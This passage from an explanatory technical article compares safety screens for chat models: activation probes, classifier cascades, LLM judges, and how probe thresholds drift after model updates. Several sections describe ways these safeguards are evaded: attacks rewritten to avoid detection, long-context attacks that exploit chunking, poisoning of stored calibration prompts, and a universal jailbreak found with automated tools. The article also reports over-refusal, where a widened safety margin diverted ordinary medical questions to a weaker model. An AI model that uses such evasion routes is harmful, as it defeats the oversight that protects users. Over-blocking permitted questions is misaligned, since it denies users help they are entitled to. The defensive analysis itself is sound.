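| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The rolling probe matches Gemini 2.5 Flash on short attacks and beats it on long ones. It misses about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash, and twice as many attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. It flags fewer harmless security questions than Flash, including 6.7% of the short ones compared with Flash's 14.1%.

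The weighted error combines these six rates with three others not in the table: false alarms on short security questions, false alarms on multi-turn security conversations, and missed jailbreaks of known types. The paper's formula weights false alarms on ordinary prompts at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on security questions at 2, but the published totals fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With the stated weight of 5, the rolling probe's error would be about 4.2% and Flash's about 3.1%, a wider gap than in the published totals.

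These figures come from test sets, not from the live service. The findings informed Google's use of probes in public versions of Gemini, but the team says its techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Passing uncertain prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash

The team also tested a two-threshold cascade that allows prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to Flash. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide and overlap.

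Sending more prompts to Flash lowered the error only up to a certain share. Beyond that, the error rose again because Flash replaced some of the probe's correct classifications with wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more expensive model, gave worse results than Flash in this role at every level of cost.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It trains its classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what the chat model may and may not help with. Anthropic reports that the first version of these classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added about 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

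The first version checked prompts and answers separately. Its successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, uses "exchange classifiers", which check the prompt first and then the answer as the chat model writes it, with the prompt as context. Because it checks answers as well as prompts, its results aren't directly comparable with those of the Gemini probes.

The final system is a cascade. A linear probe on all layers of the chat model scores every exchange. If the score is above a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score combines both:

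final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Keeping the probe's score in the second stage helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, combining them stopped more attacks than using either alone. The combination also beat a pair of text classifiers, whose scores were more alike. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and classifier.

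Training a probe to score an unfinished exchange is difficult because each label describes the whole exchange. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one may later turn to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm during the shared opening. Anthropic's training method gives more weight to the positions where the probe's score is highest, so it heavily penalises a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange but only lightly penalises a low score early in a harmful one. The method also averages scores over 16 neighbouring tokens.

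Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, as a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or fewer than one in 100 of the escalated exchanges. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

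The paper compares four systems and measures their compute use relative to Anthropic's new implementation of the first version. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production refusals | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, new implementation | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
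| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The probe explains little of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. The new implementation of the first version already refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The probe's clear advantage is that it needs less compute.

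The red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all eight questions. That is encouraging, but the vulnerability counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the rate for the cascade of two text classifiers, the average would be 1.7. No participant in the main programme found a universal jailbreak for that cascade either, but experts working outside the programme did, after substantial effort with automated tools.

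### What a cascade costs

If the second stage checks only what the first stage escalates, the average cost is:

cost per prompt = cost of first stage + (share escalated × cost of second stage)

In Anthropic's cascade of two text classifiers, the first uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes about 10% of traffic on to it. The final system replaces the first classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute. The table shows compute relative to the second stage, which is set to 1.

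| Arrangement | First stage | Share escalated | Cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-stage classifier on everything | none | 100% | 1 |
| Two text classifiers | 0.33 | 10% | 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 |
| Probe, then text classifier | about 0 | 5.5% | 0 + 0.055 = 0.055 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 7.9, which matches the eightfold saving in the paper. With two text classifiers, the first uses 77% of the compute, so making the second more efficient or escalating less would save little. When the first stage is a probe instead, nearly all of the compute is spent on escalated traffic.

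The formula also helps to check the Gemini results. The paper gives two figures for the share of prompts sent to Flash at the lowest error, 8% and about 3%. If the prompts are of similar length, sending those shares would cost about a twelfth and a thirty-third as much as using Flash on every prompt. The one-fiftieth cost figure implies a share of 2%, so it may describe a cheaper setting that still beats Flash.

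### What a cascade misses

The second stage can remove the first stage's false alarms, but it never receives the harmful prompts that the first stage clears. If the first stage catches a share *T*₁ of harmful prompts and the second catches a share *T*₂ of those it receives, then:

true positive rate of the cascade = *T*₁ × *T*₂

Even a perfect second stage can't raise this above *T*₁. In the invented example below, 1,000 harmful prompts enter a cascade whose second stage catches 95% of what it receives. The operator can choose between three thresholds for the first stage.

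| First-stage threshold | Share of traffic escalated | Lost at first stage | Lost at second stage | Caught | Cost, with second stage at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 300 | 35 | 665 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 5% | 100 | 45 | 855 | 0.05 |
| Low | 20% | 20 | 49 | 931 | 0.20 |

The low threshold takes 20 times as much compute as the high one, but only a fifth as much as running the second stage on everything. A first stage should therefore have a much lower threshold than a screen that blocks prompts by itself. For its cascade of text classifiers, Anthropic set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from its internal red-teaming.

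### Small language models as judges

Instead of training a classifier, developers can give a general-purpose language model written instructions for judging prompts. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) tested this approach at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. The judge first disregards any fictional or academic framing and identifies the core request. It then assigns a category and a level of harm, criticises its own draft verdict, and gives a final verdict with its confidence. It can also consider earlier turns of the conversation.

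The test set had 770 harmless prompts from Singapore's public-service chatbots and 159 attacks that GPT-4o generated with the PAIR method. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Screen | Latency | Precision | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.04 s | 40.3% | 15.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 1.00 s | 53.8% | 54.1% | 9.6% |
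| gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's guard model | 0.53 s | 88.6% | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as judge | 1.52 s | 82.1% | 86.8% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 2.02 s | 79.8% | 91.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 4.04 s | 97.7% | 78.6% | 0.4% |

GovTech uses Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to screen prompts for public-service chatbots. The model had the second-lowest latency of the seven judges tested and caught more attacks than gpt-oss-safeguard, but it flagged twice as many harmless prompts. If 1 in 1,000 prompts were an attack, about 2% of its flags would be correct, compared with about 17% for GPT-5.1.

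The latencies aren't a fair comparison, because Prompt Guard and Qwen3Guard ran on a laptop chip while the judges ran on commercial services. The accuracy comparison also favours the judges, because their instructions describe the same kinds of attack and harmless request as the test set, while Prompt Guard is designed to detect attempts to override instructions.

The result for Amazon's prompt-attack filter looks like a mistake. Its published precision and recall imply that it flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts but only 59 of the 159 attacks. If its labels were accidentally reversed, it actually flagged 3 harmless prompts and 100 attacks.

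When Le and colleagues turned on the judges' built-in reasoning modes, F1 fell for every model tested. Combining judges helped only slightly, raising F1 from 88.0 for the best single model to 90.1 for the best group of three. Most larger groups did worse than their best smaller subset.

A judge that takes 1.5 seconds would noticeably delay every answer if it ran before the chat model. As the second stage of a cascade that escalates 5% of prompts, it would add an average of only 0.08 seconds, though users whose prompts were escalated would still wait the full 1.5 seconds.

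### DoorDash's SafeChat

DoorDash screens messages between customers and couriers, not prompts to a chat model, but its system shows how a cascade can develop. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes a first version with three layers. A free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages, a fast language model checked the rest, and a slower, more precise one checked the 0.2% that still looked unsafe. The last model scored each message from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content.

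After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million data points and used them to train its own small classifier, which replaced the first two layers. This classifier now handles 99.8% of messages by itself, usually in under 0.3 seconds. The other 0.2% can take up to three seconds each, but add only about 0.005 seconds to the average.

In the conference talk *After It Works*, Pereira describes continually retraining a lightweight classifier on the language model's labels. This can preserve old mistakes. If the classifier clears a harmful message, the language model never labels it, so the error won't appear in the new training data unless the operator also checks a sample of cleared messages.

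### Inputs longer than the encoder's window

Many small encoders can process only 512 tokens at a time, while a chat model may accept a million. A screen that checks only the first 512 tokens misses anything later in the prompt. Splitting the prompt into pieces avoids this but creates other problems.

False alarms accumulate when a prompt is screened in pieces. A prompt of 1,040,000 tokens, the longest in the Gemini tests, is split into 2,032 pieces. If the screen wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pieces, and these errors are independent, it will flag about 1% of harmless ten-piece prompts and 87% of harmless prompts this long. The operator therefore needs a stricter threshold for flagging longer prompts, which lets more attacks through.

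A harmful request may also be recognisable only when several pieces are read together. Overlapping the pieces helps when a request crosses the boundary between two pieces, but not when its parts are far apart. Neves and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 missed every attack of one type that exploited this limit.

The rolling Gemini probe also scores short stretches of text. Unlike an encoder that reads separate pieces, it can use information from much earlier in the prompt, even with a ten-token window, because each hidden state can reflect all the earlier tokens.

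### Setting thresholds on real traffic

A threshold chosen on a public data set may give a different false positive rate in production. Anthropic set the thresholds of two of its systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In production, the first version refused 0.073% of traffic and the single exchange classifier refused 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, but an operator can't assume that will happen in another service.

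A shadow deployment measures the rate directly. DoorDash sent every image through an outside moderation service for two weeks without acting on the results, then had people review the flagged images and a sample of the others. Reviewing only flagged content can't show what a screen misses. The service raised too many false alarms, so the company chose a different model. For voice calls, DoorDash began with automatic flags and human review, and let the system end calls only after the results had become reliable.

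The right threshold also depends on how much harm a missed prompt could cause. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block to be more certain of catching dangerous ones. It widened this margin for Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in June 2026. When the classifiers flag a biology question, the service switches to a less capable model instead of refusing.

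This affected many ordinary users, including people asking about symptoms or laboratory results. In August, Anthropic changed the biology safeguards and reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that switches to the weaker model had fallen by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic kept a wider margin for cyberattacks in the next version, Fable 5.1, because that model was more capable of them.

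### When the chat model changes

A probe depends on the hidden states of one chat model, and even a small update can change them. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested the same probes after twelve kinds of update. Quantisation lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases, whereas the logit detector MULI lost more than half of its detections at a strict threshold when its model was quantised. Fine-tuning lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases.

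The damage depended on what the probe was trained to detect. Across all updates, performance fell sharply for 57% of probes for private information, 36% of probes for harmful prompts and 8% of probes that separated safe from unsafe requests in XSTest. Retraining the probes on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the information was still in the hidden states but in a different form.

AUROC can stay the same while a fixed threshold no longer gives the intended false positive rate. Suppose an update raises every prompt's score by the same amount. The ranking doesn't change, but more harmless prompts exceed the threshold. If their scores are normally distributed and the threshold initially flags 1% of them, an increase of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false positive rate to about 15%.

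Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then applied 16 public model updates. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so an operator who monitored only AUROC would have missed all of these failures.

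An operator who has kept the harmless prompts that set the original threshold can run them through the updated model and choose a new one. This brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without new labels. The operator has to protect the stored prompts, though. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

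Duan also repaired probes without new labels, by learning a mapping from the new model's hidden states back to the old model's. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, but success only required recovering half of the lost AUROC or raising AUROC above 0.70. Shire and Kim tried two such mappings. With one of them, the false positive rate at the old threshold was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. An operator who uses a mapping therefore still needs to reset the threshold.

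Changing the policy can require retraining too. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) applies one fixed policy on cyberattacks to one chat model. An operator who uses a language model as judge can edit its written instructions instead, and can replace the chat model without affecting how the judge works.

Retraining requires new hidden states. Google's team saves these to disk so it can test many probe designs quickly, which is practical because its probes use only one layer. Anthropic's probe uses every layer, and Anthropic's researchers found that moving so much data was slower than recomputing the hidden states during training.
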